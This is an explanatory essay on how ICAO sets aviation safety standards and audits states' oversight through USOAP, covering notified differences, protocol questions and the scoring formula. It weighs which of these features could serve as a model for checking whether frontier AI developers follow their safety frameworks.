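# ICAO's Standards and Audits as a Model for Checking AI Developers' Compliance with Safety Standards

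## How aviation safety is overseen, and what would be checked in AI

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is the United Nations agency that sets international technical standards for civil aviation. It dates from 1944, when governments drew up the Convention on International Civil Aviation (the Chicago Convention), and now works with 193 countries. Governments put ICAO's standards into national law and enforce them on their own airlines. Since 1999, ICAO has audited how well each government does this.

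*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an international organisation that would certify countries for the way they regulate AI, and named ICAO as one of the models for it. Companies that build the most capable AI systems have published safety commitments, but outsiders have few ways to find out whether the companies keep them. How far ICAO's example helps with this problem depends on who checks whom in aviation.

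### One airline and four layers of oversight

For United Airlines, an American carrier that flies abroad, the top layer of oversight is an international standard. ICAO's *Annex 6*, the annex to the Chicago Convention that covers the operation of aircraft, bars an airline from flying commercially without an air operator certificate from its home state. To get one, the airline must show that it has an adequate organisation, a way to control and supervise its flights, a training programme, and ground handling and maintenance arrangements that suit the flying it plans to do. The certificate stays valid only while the airline keeps all this up under the state's supervision. These provisions use the word "shall", which marks them as Standards. A state must follow a Standard or notify ICAO that it departs from it. Provisions that use "should" are Recommended Practices, which are advice.

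"Adequate" is a broad term. ICAO explains in its manual for inspectors that Annex 6 sets broad objectives rather than methods, and gives more detail there on acceptable ways of meeting them. The national authority judges whether a particular airline meets the objectives.

ICAO has no power over United. Its standards reach the airline only through American law, and ICAO calls their interpretation and implementation "a sovereign regulatory responsibility of state authorities". Under the statute quoted in the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) *Introduction to Certification*, the head of the agency must issue an operating certificate on finding, after investigation, that the applicant is properly equipped and able to operate safely. In Britain, Article 103 of *The Air Navigation Order 2016* forbids anyone to fly a British-registered aircraft commercially without a certificate from the British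 authority. Kenya's authority, the KCAA, repeats the text of Annex 6 almost word for word. Lawmakers also have to update their rules as the standards change. One such update, Canada Gazette's *Regulations Amending the Canadian Aviation Regulations (ICAO-related Amendments)* (2025), sets a maximum penalty of $1,000 for an individual and $5,000 for a corporation for violating one provision.

The third layer is the authority's own work on the airline. An American applicant goes through five phases, of which the assessments of design and performance matter most here. According to the FAA's *Completing the Certification Process*, inspectors first read the airline's documents for each process next to the regulation that governs it, and decide whether the design meets both the letter and the intent of the rule. They look for policies and procedures that let the company manage its hazards, rather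 than an absence of hazards, which the FAA considers impractical in aviation. An airline with excellent manuals can still fail the performance assessment that follows, in which inspectors watch it at work in tabletop exercises, evacuation demonstrations and finally proving flights, and check that each aircraft conforms to its type design.

The FAA keeps reviewing airlines after certifying them, though not always well. The Independent reported that an inspector general, a watchdog inside the American government, reviewed the FAA's oversight of United from May 2024 to December 2025. The review found that FAA inspectors lacked training in how to access and use United's safety data, which kept them from fully evaluating maintenance problems and trends in risk. The inspector general recommended that the FAA reconsider its staffing rules and commission an independent survey of inspectors' workloads.

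Other countries have a stake in that supervision, because United's aircraft land on their runways. Under Annex 6, they must recognise the American certificate as valid if the requirements behind it are at least equal to ICAO's Standards. They must also run their own checks on foreign airlines in their territory, but a few inspections at an airport cannot replace years of supervision at the airline's base. So they need a way to know whether the FAA does its job.

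The fourth layer is ICAO's Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP), which it launched in January 1999 in response to widespread concern about the adequacy of safety oversight worldwide. An audit examines a state's safety oversight system, meaning the laws, agencies, inspectors and procedures by which the state checks its aviation industry. By January 2025 ICAO had carried out USOAP activities in 187 states. The latest audit of the United States, its first since 2007, took place on 10–24 July 2024, according to *USOAP Audit of the United States*, a presentation by American officials on what they learned from it. The Express Tribune reported that ICAO was sending 12 auditors from 10 countries with 790 questions, and that they would review the FAA, the National Transportation Safety Board, the Defense Department, the Federal Communications Commission and other agencies. The newspaper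 listed only government bodies, not airlines such as United.

### Audits of nations, not of airlines

A "national audit" in this system is therefore ICAO's audit of a nation, not a government's audit of its own industry. The FAA and its counterparts do the latter. ICAO does not license airlines or inspect them for safety, and it states that its audits "do not cover airlines, airports or other industry operators".

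Even in countries with long experience of aviation, people confuse audits of a government's safety oversight with audits of its airlines. In 2023 ICAO audited Canada and gave it a score of 65.1%, down from 95% in 2005, according to *Deputy Minister's appearance at the Committee of the Whole* (2025), a briefing from Transport Canada, the ministry that regulates Canadian aviation. When a draft of the result leaked, the press reported a C grade. Air Canada's reply is quoted in the headline of Travelweek's *It was not an audit of the safe operation of Canadian aircraft*. The airline had an interest in saying this, but it was correct. The score described Transport Canada's rules and oversight, which the ministry had to fix. In 2026 it was still issuing interim orders to bring Canadian rules into line with ICAO's standards after audits in 2023 and 2025, according to AIN's *Transport Canada Moves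 To More Fully Align with ICAO* (2026).

ICAO's auditors also visited Air Canada, Montreal's airport and the air traffic control company Nav Canada, Travelweek noted. Such visits let auditors compare the authority's account of its supervision with the company's experience of it. The auditors use what they learn to assess the authority, and they do not give the airline a score or certificate.

Airlines themselves undergo a separate international audit. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), their trade association, runs the IATA Operational Safety Audit, which airlines must pass to be members. Jazz Aviation's *Jazz renews IATA Operational Safety Audit certification through October 2028* (2026) describes one such audit, in which auditors spent a week on site in Halifax and Toronto in June 2026 and finished in September. The airline must repeat the audit within two years. The audit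 covers an airline's operational management and control systems, and since 2024 its scope has varied with the airline's particular risks. It is a closer precedent than ICAO's programme for checking whether a particular company follows a particular standard, although it is run by an association of the companies being audited.

### What there would be to check in AI

The AI counterpart of the airline is the frontier AI developer, a company such as OpenAI or Google DeepMind that trains AI models at or near the most capable level. Definitions of the frontier differ. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as general-purpose models whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. Trager and colleagues define it as broadly trained general-purpose models capable enough to pose risks to public safety. A model that was dangerous two years ago is still dangerous,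 but it is no longer a frontier model under the first definition, so a regime that relied on that definition alone would stop checking it.

The counterpart of the aircraft is the model, but the analogy is weaker here because a model can be copied. A model consists essentially of its weights, the numbers produced by training, and anyone who copies them can run it. Trager and colleagues point out that using a current system takes relatively little computing power compared with building one, so a thief avoids most of the expense of development. The original developer cannot monitor how people use the copy or recall it. An aviation inspector who reads a maintenance manual or sits in the cockpit on a proving flight takes away nothing that would let a stranger fly the aircraft, but an AI inspector with full access to the weights could leak the whole model through malice or carelessness. Brundage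 and colleagues list model theft among the risks that auditors should examine, so an auditor could cause one of the harms the audit is meant to prevent.

In AI, the counterpart of an ICAO standard is mostly a safety framework, a developer's own published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do when a model crosses a threshold. Suppose a framework commits a company to testing each new model for the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and to holding back any model above a certain score until the company has added particular safeguards. One can ask whether that policy is good, including whether the score is in the right place and whether the safeguards would stop a determined person. A separate question is whether the company followed the policy, which would mean running the test before release, on the version it released, and holding the model back if the score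 was too high.

Whether a standard is good and whether a developer complies with it are separate questions. A developer can comply fully with a weak framework or violate a strict one. In aviation, ICAO sets the standard and the FAA decides whether United meets it, but a frontier AI developer writes its own framework and can change it. If outsiders checked only compliance, the developer with the vaguest promises would pass most easily. To address this, Brundage and colleagues ask auditors to assess a company against applicable regulations and industry best practice as well as its own stated policies. This helps where regulation or an agreed practice exists.

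A third-party compliance review is an independent check of whether a developer follows its framework or some other standard. Reviewers currently have little information to work with. Brundage and colleagues write that most outside assessments rely on public information and publicly accessible products. Developers who give assessors more access usually do so through individually negotiated contracts, and they can strongly influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessors publish.

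### The two chains side by side

The table pairs each link in the aviation oversight chain with its nearest equivalent in AI. The auditor has two rows because, in aviation, different bodies audit the authority and the company.

| Link | Civil aviation | Frontier AI in late 2026 | State of the AI link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard-setter | ICAO | Developers write their own safety frameworks; no body issues technical standards that states worldwide must adopt or formally depart from | Partly filled |
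| National authority | FAA, Transport Canada and their counterparts, which certify airlines and can withdraw the certificate | The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that reach frontier developers, but none of these laws makes a developer hold an operating licence | Partly filled |
| Company | An airline with an air operator certificate | A frontier AI developer with no equivalent certificate | Filled, without the certificate |
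| Product | An aircraft that must conform to its type design | A model, in the form of weights that a thief can copy; no approved design to compare it with | Filled, without the approval |
| Auditor of the authority | ICAO, through USOAP | None | Empty |
| Auditor of the company | The authority's inspectors, and IATA's audit programme | Outside assessors, mostly with public information | Partly filled |

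The empty row is the one that ICAO fills in aviation. Trager and colleagues want to fill it with jurisdictional certification, the international approval of a state's system for regulating AI. Domestic regulators would deal with the developers, and the international body would deal only with the regulators. Trager and colleagues see this as an advantage because states with leading AI companies would have less reason to fear that inspection would spread their secrets. But this kind of audit requires a domestic regulator to examine. In July 2024 ICAO's team could question an agency that had inspectors, files and decades of certificates. A team auditing how states supervise AI developers today would find no such agency in many countries.

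A second difficulty is that filling the empty row would not by itself show whether a particular AI company follows safety standards, which is what most people want to know. Even a high score for a state's AI regulator would not show this, just as Canada's score did not show whether Air Canada followed its own manuals. Finding out requires checks on the company itself. ICAO leaves those checks to national authorities, but AI has no certificate to withdraw and no inspectors with an established right to enter a company's premises.

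The timing of checks also differs between aviation and AI. An airline endangers its passengers when it flies, so a check before the first commercial flight is early enough. Brundage and colleagues argue that an AI model can cause harm even if its developer never releases it, for example through use inside the company. They also argue that changes to a system can make an audit's conclusion misleading within days or weeks. The United States went nearly 17 years between ICAO audits, although ICAO also collects safety information from states between audits. These differences raise the question of which parts of aviation oversight AI governance can copy largely unchanged and which it must build differently.

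## How ICAO standards are adopted and departed from

ICAO manages over 12,000 Standards and Recommended Practices in the 19 annexes to the Chicago Convention, and usually takes about two years to turn a proposal into an adopted provision. Its authority to write these provisions comes from Article 37 of the *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944), in which states commit to work together to secure "the highest practicable degree of uniformity" in their aviation rules. The article lists eleven subjects on which ICAO adopts standards, including the airworthiness of aircraft and the investigation of accidents, and also covers other matters of safety, regularity and efficiency as they arise.

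Paragraph 2.2.1 of Annex 18, on the transport of dangerous goods by air, is a Standard that requires each state to take the measures needed to achieve compliance with the Technical Instructions, a separate ICAO document with the detailed rules for such cargo. *Aviation Safety and ICAO* (Huang, 2009) traces the Standard's history through the Council's minutes. Dangerous goods are not among the eleven subjects listed in Article 37. When the annex was discussed in 1981, Egypt's representative asked whether ICAO had the power to adopt it, since Article 35 lets each state regulate what aircraft carry over its territory. The reply was that no state had objected during five years of study, and that the right in Article 35 did not prevent states from accepting a common rule.

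### From a panel's draft to a rule in force

Panels of experts do most of the drafting. The Dangerous Goods Panel prepared the first version of Annex 18 and its later amendments. A panel normally has no more than 15 members. States and international organisations nominate them, but they sit in a personal capacity and are supposed to give their professional opinion rather than their government's position. Panels must also make sure the provisions are practical for the people who will use them, according to *ICAO Air Navigation Commission & Panels*, a guide from IFATCA, the international federation of air traffic controllers.

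The drafts then go to the Air Navigation Commission, a body of nineteen people with experience in aeronautics. The Commission considers Standards and recommends them to the Council for adoption, according to ICAO's *Air Navigation Commission*. It reviews a draft, sends it to states and international organisations for comment, and reviews it again in light of their comments.

Panels are quicker than the large meetings, open to every state, that used to do much of this work, but most states have no seat on them. Huang adds that experts from developing countries lack the money and technical support that experts from rich ones have. All states can comment later, but by then the package is finished, and higher bodies find it hard to reopen. Large meetings had problems too. In the 1970s, one recommended an American-Australian landing system for airports over a British design that many experts thought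 more advanced, a choice the writer Sochor attributed mainly to politics.

The Council, which has 36 elected member states, adopts a standard by the two-thirds vote that Article 90 requires. That is 24 states, or about an eighth of ICAO's membership. The Council then submits the text to every member state. The text takes effect after three months, or a longer period that the Council sets, unless a majority of all member states register their disapproval. A state that does nothing therefore counts as accepting the text, whereas an ordinary treaty binds a government only if it takes a step to join.

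ICAO has 193 members, so 97 would have to disapprove a Standard to stop it. No annex or amendment has ever been stopped this way. Huang explains that a state with a serious objection will raise it during the consultations, and that collecting 97 disapprovals in a few months would be very hard. He concludes that the Council has almost unqualified power to legislate in practice, subject to each state's right to depart from the result. An AI organisation on this model would give similar power to a board made up of a minority of its member states. That may be why Trager and colleagues want the board to include both states with frontier AI developers and states without them.

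After the Council adopts a new Standard, states can block it until its effective date and should apply it from its applicability date. *ICAO Amendment Process* gives a typical calendar: the Council adopts an amendment in March, and it becomes effective about four months later and applicable in November.

Even this schedule was too slow for dangerous goods. The Air Navigation Commission told the Council in 1981 that about 10% of the Technical Instructions would change each year, while amending an annex took 18 to 24 months. Its solution was to keep the details in the Instructions and have a single Standard in the annex refer to them. The Council can approve a new edition of the Instructions by a simple majority of 19 states, and member states must then follow it without a fresh vote on the annex. France's representative did not want this to become a precedent. This arrangement is one of the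 more useful parts of ICAO's rulebook to copy for AI, because the details of a safety test may go out of date in months.

### National law and notified differences

Once the Council has adopted a Standard, each state has to write it into its own rules, and many fall behind. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*, which covers 2022 to 2024, found that a third of member states had trouble establishing procedures to amend their aviation laws or regulations in time. Some states had adopted another country's regulations, and 35% of these had no thorough process for updating them when the annexes changed. Some Standards therefore have little effect for years. ICAO adopted provisions on fatigue among air traffic controllers in 2016, and they became applicable in 2020, yet only 52% of states have set limits on matters such as working hours,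 and 30% have shown that they monitor them.

Under Article 38, a state that finds it impracticable to comply with a Standard, or considers different rules necessary, must immediately notify ICAO of the difference between its own practice and the Standard. If the Council amends a Standard, a state that does not change its rules to match has sixty days from the amendment's adoption to give notice or say what it proposes to do. The Council must then inform all other states of the difference. Article 38 does not require ICAO's consent to a difference, and it gives the Council no power to reject one.

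The United States used this right against paragraph 2.2.1. During the debate, its representative told the Council that he could not guarantee compliance with every detail of the Technical Instructions, because American law required the government to issue regulations itself. He proposed making the paragraph a Recommended Practice. When the Council adopted it as a Standard, the United States notified a difference, and Huang found that in January 2007 it was still the only country to have done so. The United States objected to accepting in advance whatever ICAO might put into the next edition, not to regulating dangerous cargo.

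A notice can also be much narrower. A state that accepts the Technical Instructions in general but has a different rule on a particular point reports only a "variation" on that point. Other states and their airlines can then see which detail to look up.

### Do the Standards bind?

The American proposal to downgrade paragraph 2.2.1 makes sense only if Standards and Recommended Practices have different legal effects. ICAO's Assembly, in which all member states sit, distinguished them in 1947 by calling Standards "necessary" and Recommended Practices only "desirable", according to *Enhancing the Enforcement Powers of ICAO in Aviation Safety and Security* (Aquilina, 2024). In Annex 18, paragraph 2.2.1 is a Standard, while paragraph 2.3, which asks states to apply the same rules to domestic flights, is a Recommended Practice. A state that disregards paragraph 2.3 does not break the Convention,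 and Article 38 does not oblige it to notify anyone. The Assembly has since reduced the difference somewhat by asking states to explain any failure to follow either kind of provision.

Scholars disagree about how much legal force even the Standards have. Albisinni (2022) regards them as highly effective although "not formally binding". On this view they are soft law, meaning norms that states generally follow without a strict legal duty to do so. The records of 1944 give this view some support. Edward Warner, presenting a committee's report to the Chicago conference, told the delegates that the annexes "are given no compulsory force" and that any state could adopt regulations to suit its own needs. The Convention describes the standards as annexes only "for convenience", which suggests that the drafters did not mean them to be part of the treaty.

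Thomas Buergenthal, a legal scholar whose work Huang discusses at length, went further and concluded that states realistically have no obligation to comply with Standards. Article 38 lets a state depart from a Standard it finds impracticable, and the state itself decides what is practicable. Buergenthal accepted that it must decide in good faith, but thought a government could always find some practical reason not to comply.

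Those who think that Standards are binding rely on Articles 38 and 90, of which Article 38 is the better evidence. The wording of Article 90, which refers to annexes "coming into force", would be odd if Standards were only advice, but the annexes also contain Recommended Practices, which everyone agrees are advice. Huang, who makes the argument from Article 90, concedes that the wording may be the result of hasty drafting. On Article 38, Assad Kotaite, then president of ICAO's Council, described the arrangement in 1995 as "a watertight system" in which states must either comply or file differences. Huang likewise treats compliance as the rule and a notified difference as the exception. Both men worked for ICAO, which has an interest in the authority of its own standards, but Aquilina, writing from the University of Malta, also considers Standards obligatory for a state that has not opted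 out.

The two camps disagree less than their terms suggest. Both accept that a state may depart from a Standard, and Article 38 requires a state that does so to give notice. A state must therefore comply or notify, and Buergenthal was right that it can nearly always choose to notify. But calling the Standards "non-binding" is misleading, because it implies that a state may depart from one without telling anyone. Over the high seas, states don't have the option to depart, because Article 12 puts the rules established under the Convention in force there.

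Under Article 84, a state can take a disagreement about the Convention or its annexes to the Council, and can appeal the Council's decision to an arbitral tribunal or an international court. Aquilina notes that no state has ever used this procedure over another's failure to conform to a Standard. The duty to comply or notify, though clear as written, is therefore untested in litigation.

### Silent departures

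To notify ICAO of its differences, a state must compare thousands of provisions with its own law and with what its inspectors and companies actually do. ICAO found that in 2022–2024 over 60% of audited states had an effective system for identifying and notifying differences, slightly more than in the previous three years. States must also publish significant differences in their Aeronautical Information Publication, the official reference for anyone flying in the country, and 80% of states had difficulties with this. Only 43% had used ICAO's online tool for filing differences.

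These percentages count states, not differences, so we can't use them to work out how many departures go unreported. A state with a good system may still miss some, and one without a system may happen to follow most of the Standards. But the percentages are a reason to interpret the existing notices cautiously. Only the United States had filed a difference to paragraph 2.2.1, which might mean that every other country complied with it or that some had never checked.

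The causes that ICAO lists mostly concern capacity. Authorities have too few trained staff, the provisions are complex or awkwardly worded, and it is hard to judge how far a national practice meets them. Some procedures leave out the technical and legal experts who could make that judgment, or set unrealistic deadlines. ICAO does not list deliberate concealment, though an audit of procedures would be a poor way to detect it.

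An undeclared departure does more damage than a declared one because other countries continue to rely on the Standard. Under Article 33, countries must recognise each other's airworthiness certificates and crew licences if these were issued under requirements that meet ICAO's minimum standards. Annex 6 gives airlines' certificates the same conditional recognition. A state that falls below the minimum standards without declaring it continues to receive this recognition, although its certificates no longer qualify.

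Because the United States declared its difference on dangerous goods, a foreign airline knows that it must look up the American rules before it flies such cargo there. If another country also failed to apply the current Technical Instructions but told nobody, an airline would load its cargo according to the current edition and assume that ground staff at the destination had trained on the same one. It might learn of the mismatch only when somebody mishandled a package. Similarly, if an AI developer announced that it had skipped a test promised in its safety framework, customers and regulators could at least take precautions that they would not otherwise know to take.

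States have some reason not to declare departures, because doing so can restrict their aircraft and pilots. If an aircraft failed to meet an international airworthiness standard when its home state certified it, Article 39 requires a full list of the failures on or attached to its certificate. The same rule applies to the licence of a pilot who doesn't fully meet the international conditions for it. Under Article 40, neither the aircraft nor the pilot may then take part in international flights without the permission of each state they enter. An authority that declares departures can therefore leave its airlines worse off than one that doesn't, at least until someone discovers the undeclared departures.

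Giving notice of a dangerous practice does not make it safe, either. Annex 17, on security, requires states to keep unauthorised weapons and explosives off aircraft. Huang doubts that a state could lawfully file a difference to this Standard, and expects that many countries would ban flights from any state that did. But they could do so only if they knew about the departure, so when a state does not report one itself, someone else has to check.

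## How ICAO audits a state

A USOAP audit is made up of several hundred standard questions, called protocol questions. When ICAO's auditors examine how a state regulates its airports, for example, they ask whether it has a working procedure for identifying differences from Annex 14, the annex on aerodromes, and notifying ICAO of them. The auditors mark the state satisfactory or not satisfactory on each question that applies to it, and ICAO turns the marks into a percentage.

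### Choosing a state and collecting its documents

Since 2013, ICAO's audit programme has taken the form of a "continuous monitoring approach" (CMA). Each year ICAO draws up an audit plan, prioritising states by risk rather than auditing them in a fixed order. *Overview of USOAP CMA* (2023), a set of ICAO workshop slides, lists the main indicators, including the state's last score, the date of its last audit, its international traffic, its accident rate and its progress in fixing problems found in earlier audits. ICAO also considers major changes in a state's aviation law or in the organisation of its authority, and tries to balance the regions. It schedules only as many audits as its budget and staff allow.

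A state that expects a poor result has the most reason to put off its audit, and states postponed ten activities in 2022–2024. ICAO asks for at least 120 days' notice of a postponement. Except in unusual circumstances, it invites states that give less notice to refund the costs it cannot recover. It can also send a mandatory information request, which the state must answer under its memorandum of understanding with ICAO. If the answer is late, incomplete or unclear, ICAO can record a finding against the state without visiting. Between 2022 and 2024 it carried out off-site reviews of this kind on Russia, Egypt and Rwanda.

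Before the auditors arrive, the state answers the protocol questions itself on ICAO's online platform. ICAO's *USOAP CMA Workshop* (2024) explains that the state gives its own status for each question, justifies it in remarks and attaches evidence. The state also completes a questionnaire about its aviation activity and a checklist that compares its rules with the annexes. ICAO uses this material to choose which states to audit, decide what an audit will cover and prepare the team, but does not validate it. A state cannot raise its score by rating itself highly, because only ICAO can change the official mark.

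### Eight audit areas and eight critical elements

Each protocol question belongs to one audit area and one critical element. The eight audit areas are legislation, the organisation of the aviation authority, personnel licensing, aircraft operations, airworthiness, accident investigation, air navigation services and aerodromes. The eight critical elements are the parts of a safety oversight system, which ICAO defines in Annex 19, on safety management.

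The table gives the number of questions for each element in the 2020 edition, which ICAO used from January 2022 until mid-2025. The examples come from the aerodromes area. ICAO's *USOAP CMA Protocol Questions* (2026) reproduces the questions for that area and the guidance to auditors.

| Critical element | Questions | What auditors look for at aerodromes (one example) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Primary aviation legislation | 30 | Power to control building that would attract birds and animals to an airport |
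| 2. Specific operating regulations | 109 | Regulations on the certification of airports |
| 3. State system and functions | 72 | Enough staff in the authority to carry out its tasks |
| 4. Qualified technical personnel | 51 | A formal training programme for inspectors |
| 5. Technical guidance, tools and safety-critical information | 130 | A written process for certifying airports |
| 6. Licensing, certification, authorisation and approval | 233 | Files showing that the authority applied that process consistently |
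| 7. Surveillance | 113 | Procedures for inspecting certified airports, with completed checklists |
| 8. Resolution of safety issues | 52 | Action against an airport that does not fix a problem in reasonable time |

ICAO calls elements 1 to 5 "establishment", which means setting up the system by passing laws, creating an authority, hiring inspectors and writing procedures. It calls elements 6 to 8 "implementation", which means using the system to issue licences, supervise the people and companies that hold them, and get safety problems fixed. For example, in the element 5 questions on certifying airports, auditors read the written process and check that it includes steps such as evaluating the airport's manual and the competence of its staff, so a well-drafted document is enough to pass. Under element 6, they sample files for real airports to see whether the authority followed the process,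 so the authority needs a record of work it has done.

Of the 790 questions, 392 concern establishment and 398 concern implementation. If all of them applied, a state with exemplary laws, staff and manuals could score almost 50% even if it had never certified or inspected anything.

The division is not exact. Under element 4, for example, auditors sample recruitment files to check that inspectors have the required qualifications. ICAO classifies 525 of the 790 questions as needing a visit to the country. Only 398 concern implementation, so at least 127 of the questions about laws, staff and guidance must also need a visit.

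### On site

A full audit usually takes about two weeks. In 2024, auditors were in Armenia from 24 January to 5 February and in China from 16 to 30 April. ICAO adjusts the length of the visit and the size of the team to the complexity of the country's aviation.

The slides summarise the rule on evidence as "Show me." If a state has no evidence, or too little, the auditors mark it not satisfactory. An authority that inspected an airport but kept no record gets the same mark as one that never inspected it. This is hard on badly organised authorities, but it spares the auditors from proving that something did not happen. An auditor of AI developers who used the same rule would treat an undocumented safety test as one the company had not run.

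The guidance for each question lists what the auditors will check. For the question on staffing at the airport regulator, they review how the regulator works out how many staff it needs, and check that it has access to specialists in fields such as engineering, firefighting and wildlife control. They also review whether it can carry out all its tasks, from updating regulations to resolving safety problems. A state must meet every applicable item to get a satisfactory mark, and there is no partial credit.

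States can read the audit questions and guidance in advance. This makes audits more consistent and gives a willing authority a list of what to fix, but it also encourages states to prepare for the questions. ICAO found that authorities overseeing air navigation services often write guidance for their inspectors that mirrors the protocol questions, although inspectors need checklists for verifying particular details. Such guidance usually doesn't make clear what an inspector should verify or how.

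Visits to airports and companies give auditors some protection against this. For example, one question is whether the state makes sure that airport fire crews meet minimum response times. Auditors evaluate the state's mechanism for this, read the authority's own audit reports, and then check at an airport. They also check whether firefighters have protective clothing and breathing equipment. Missing equipment counts against the state, because its inspectors should have noticed and acted.

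The audit goes beyond ICAO's Standards, and a state can lose marks for not following advice. The question on emergency access roads at airports cites Recommended Practices and a procedures manual instead, although ICAO tells states that all its questions are linked to Standards. Auditors can also record a finding because a state has not applied ICAO's guidance material.

### Findings, corrective action and validation

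Each question marked "not satisfactory" now produces one finding. ICAO's *Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Manual* (2011) still allowed a finding to combine several related deficiencies. Having one finding per question makes it easier to see which mark a repair should change.

The state must write a corrective action plan that deals with all the deficiencies in the finding, carry it out, and report its progress on the online platform. The mark stays the same until ICAO has verified the evidence, which it can do in two main ways.

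In an ICAO Coordinated Validation Mission, a team returns to the country to collect and assess evidence that the state has fixed problems ICAO already identified, without conducting a new audit. ICAO then validates the evidence at its headquarters in Montreal. In off-site validation, the specialists stay at headquarters and review documents that the state sends. ICAO limits this method to questions that do not need a visit, mainly those about legislation, regulations and procedures. For example, specialists can confirm from Montreal that a new regulation fills a gap, but they usually need to examine inspectors' files on site to judge whether the inspectors now visit airports on schedule.

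The wait for a validation mission varies widely. Armenia received one in August 2024, six months after its audit, while Albania waited from July 2022 until December 2024. A state that has fixed the problems in its system may therefore keep an outdated low score for years unless ICAO can validate the fixes from headquarters. A score can also stay too high. If half of an authority's inspectors resign after an audit, the state's score does not fall until ICAO finds out and changes the marks.

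### How ICAO calculates the score

ICAO calls the result the effective implementation score. The formula is:

**effective implementation (%) = satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions × 100**

Take an invented state that ICAO audits with all 790 questions of the 2020 edition. It does not design or build aircraft, has no heliports and never gets snow, so 40 questions do not apply and 750 remain. The auditors mark 515 of these satisfactory:

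515 ÷ 750 × 100 = 68.67%

This happens to equal the global average at the end of 2024. The other 235 questions produce findings. If the state resolves 30 of them and ICAO verifies the repairs, the number of satisfactory questions rises to 545:

545 ÷ 750 × 100 = 72.67%

Each question is worth about 0.13 percentage points, whatever its subject. ICAO also applies the formula to each audit area and each critical element, which shows where a state is weak.

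Because all questions count equally, an element's weight in the overall score depends on how many questions ICAO has written about it. Licensing and certification account for almost 30% of the 790 questions, and the resolution of safety issues for less than 7%. According to the 2011 manual, ICAO used to calculate the percentage of failures for each of the eight critical elements and average them, so each element counted for 12.5%. A state that identifies problems but does not get them fixed now loses about half as much of its score as it would have under the old formula.

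A group of experts who reviewed the programme worried about a similar imbalance between audit areas. They wanted ICAO to cap the number of questions and spread them so that no area counted disproportionately towards the overall score, according to ICAO's *Report on the Evolution of the USOAP CMA*. They also noted that eight questions dealt with notifying differences and 13 with granting exemptions. Some of these repeat the same point in different areas, so a state can lose several marks for one weakness.

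### Equal scores, different dangers

Suppose two states each have 515 satisfactory marks out of 750, a score of 68.67%. State A's airport regulator has no job descriptions, keeps poor training records and has no proper filing system. Passengers are at greater risk in State B. Its regulator has none of these problems, but it has certified only some of the airports that need a certificate, has no procedures for inspecting them afterwards, and does nothing when an airport ignores a safety problem.

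To tell such states apart, ICAO has designated 212 of the 790 questions as priority questions. A state that fails one of these may be unable to identify or resolve dangers in flying, or to carry out the basics of accident investigation. The priority questions cover certification, inspection procedures and enforcement, but not job descriptions, training records or filing.

ICAO calculates the priority-question score with the same formula. If 200 priority questions apply to each state, and State A is satisfactory on 180 and State B on 110, they score 90% and 55%. ICAO advises a state with a low priority score to correct the weaknesses urgently, because a low score can indicate a higher risk of a significant safety concern, which is ICAO's public warning about a state's oversight.

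ICAO also calculates an implementation score, using only the questions on elements 6 to 8. A state with good laws but inspectors who do little would score low on it. Member states can see both scores on ICAO's online platform.

The priority score reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because every priority question still has the same weight. The choice of priority questions also reflects judgment. The list includes the response times of airport fire crews but leaves out their protective clothing and whether there are enough trained people to operate the equipment. Someone deciding whether State B is safe to fly in would still need to read the findings.

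### From an audit cycle to continuous monitoring

ICAO's first assessments, which began in 1996, were voluntary, and only the assessed state received the full report. The mandatory audits that followed in 1999 covered three annexes, on personnel licensing, aircraft operations and airworthiness. In 2005 ICAO extended the audits to all the safety-related annexes and began a cycle in which every member state had to host at least one. It carried out about 40 audits a year until the cycle ended in December 2010.

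ICAO itself said that the cycle of repeated audits burdened states and made poor use of its resources. Auditing every state also takes little account of risk, since a state with an excellent record takes an audit slot that a state in difficulty may need more. An audit describes a system only as it was during the visit. In 2010 ICAO's Assembly called for information on states' safety performance to reach other states and the travelling public continuously.

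After a two-year transition, ICAO launched continuous monitoring in January 2013. Between audits, it now collects information from states and from partners such as the FAA, IATA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, some of which run their own audits. When a full audit seems unnecessary, ICAO can conduct a focused audit, which covers a single area or only the priority questions.

In "continuous monitoring", "continuous" refers to the flow of information. Full audits have become much rarer. ICAO carried out 36 in 2022–2024, or 12 a year, and at that rate it would take 16 years to audit all 193 member states once. The pandemic explains only part of this. ICAO's *Internal Audit Report on the Aviation Safety Audit Process* says that ICAO suspended its visits in March 2020 but that the programme recovered fully during 2022–2024. By the end of 2024, 34 member states had still received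 no activity under continuous monitoring.

ICAO's audits of a state can be many years apart. The Polish Civil Aviation Authority, for example, expects an audit about every ten years. The first, in 2008, covered all areas. The second, in 2018, covered only accident investigation and aerodromes, and the next is due in 2028. ICAO may therefore go 20 years without auditing Poland's supervision of its airlines.

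In the meantime, ICAO depends heavily on what states report about themselves, which it does not validate. Some of the information from its partners is more independent, but ICAO receives it only under agreements with them. Continuous monitoring lets ICAO direct its few visits to where the risk seems greatest. That is a reasonable way to use a small budget in aviation, where regulators change slowly, but it would suit frontier AI less well because an audit there can go out of date much faster.

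### The 2024 questions and the changes of 2026

ICAO revises the protocol questions periodically, and a revision can change a state's score even if nothing in the state has changed. When ICAO replaced the 2017 edition's 943 questions with the 2020 edition's 790, the global average fell by 1.53%. Anyone comparing a state's scores over time needs to know which edition each score is based on.

The 2024 edition has 851 questions and applies to audits and validations that began after 1 July 2025. ICAO is gradually moving states' existing marks to the new edition, and gives each state at least six months between this move and its next audit or validation. If ICAO merges a question that a state passed with one that it failed, the state fails the merged question.

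Most of the additions concern safety management, and ICAO delayed their use, announcing in a January 2026 bulletin that they would apply to activities starting after 1 August 2026. Some deal with safety management systems, which are a company's procedures for finding hazards in its own work and reducing the risks. For example, auditors now ask whether the state ensures that airports identify hazards, assess the risks and limit them, and they visit an airport to check the answer. These are the protocol questions most similar to a check on an AI developer's safety framework.

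Another 16 questions form a ninth audit area, the state safety programme, through which a government manages aviation safety nationwide. States receive a separate score for this area and one for each of its components, such as risk management. ICAO's *Update on USOAP CMA SSP Protocol Questions* (2026) notes that the results of several of the new questions may affect one another.

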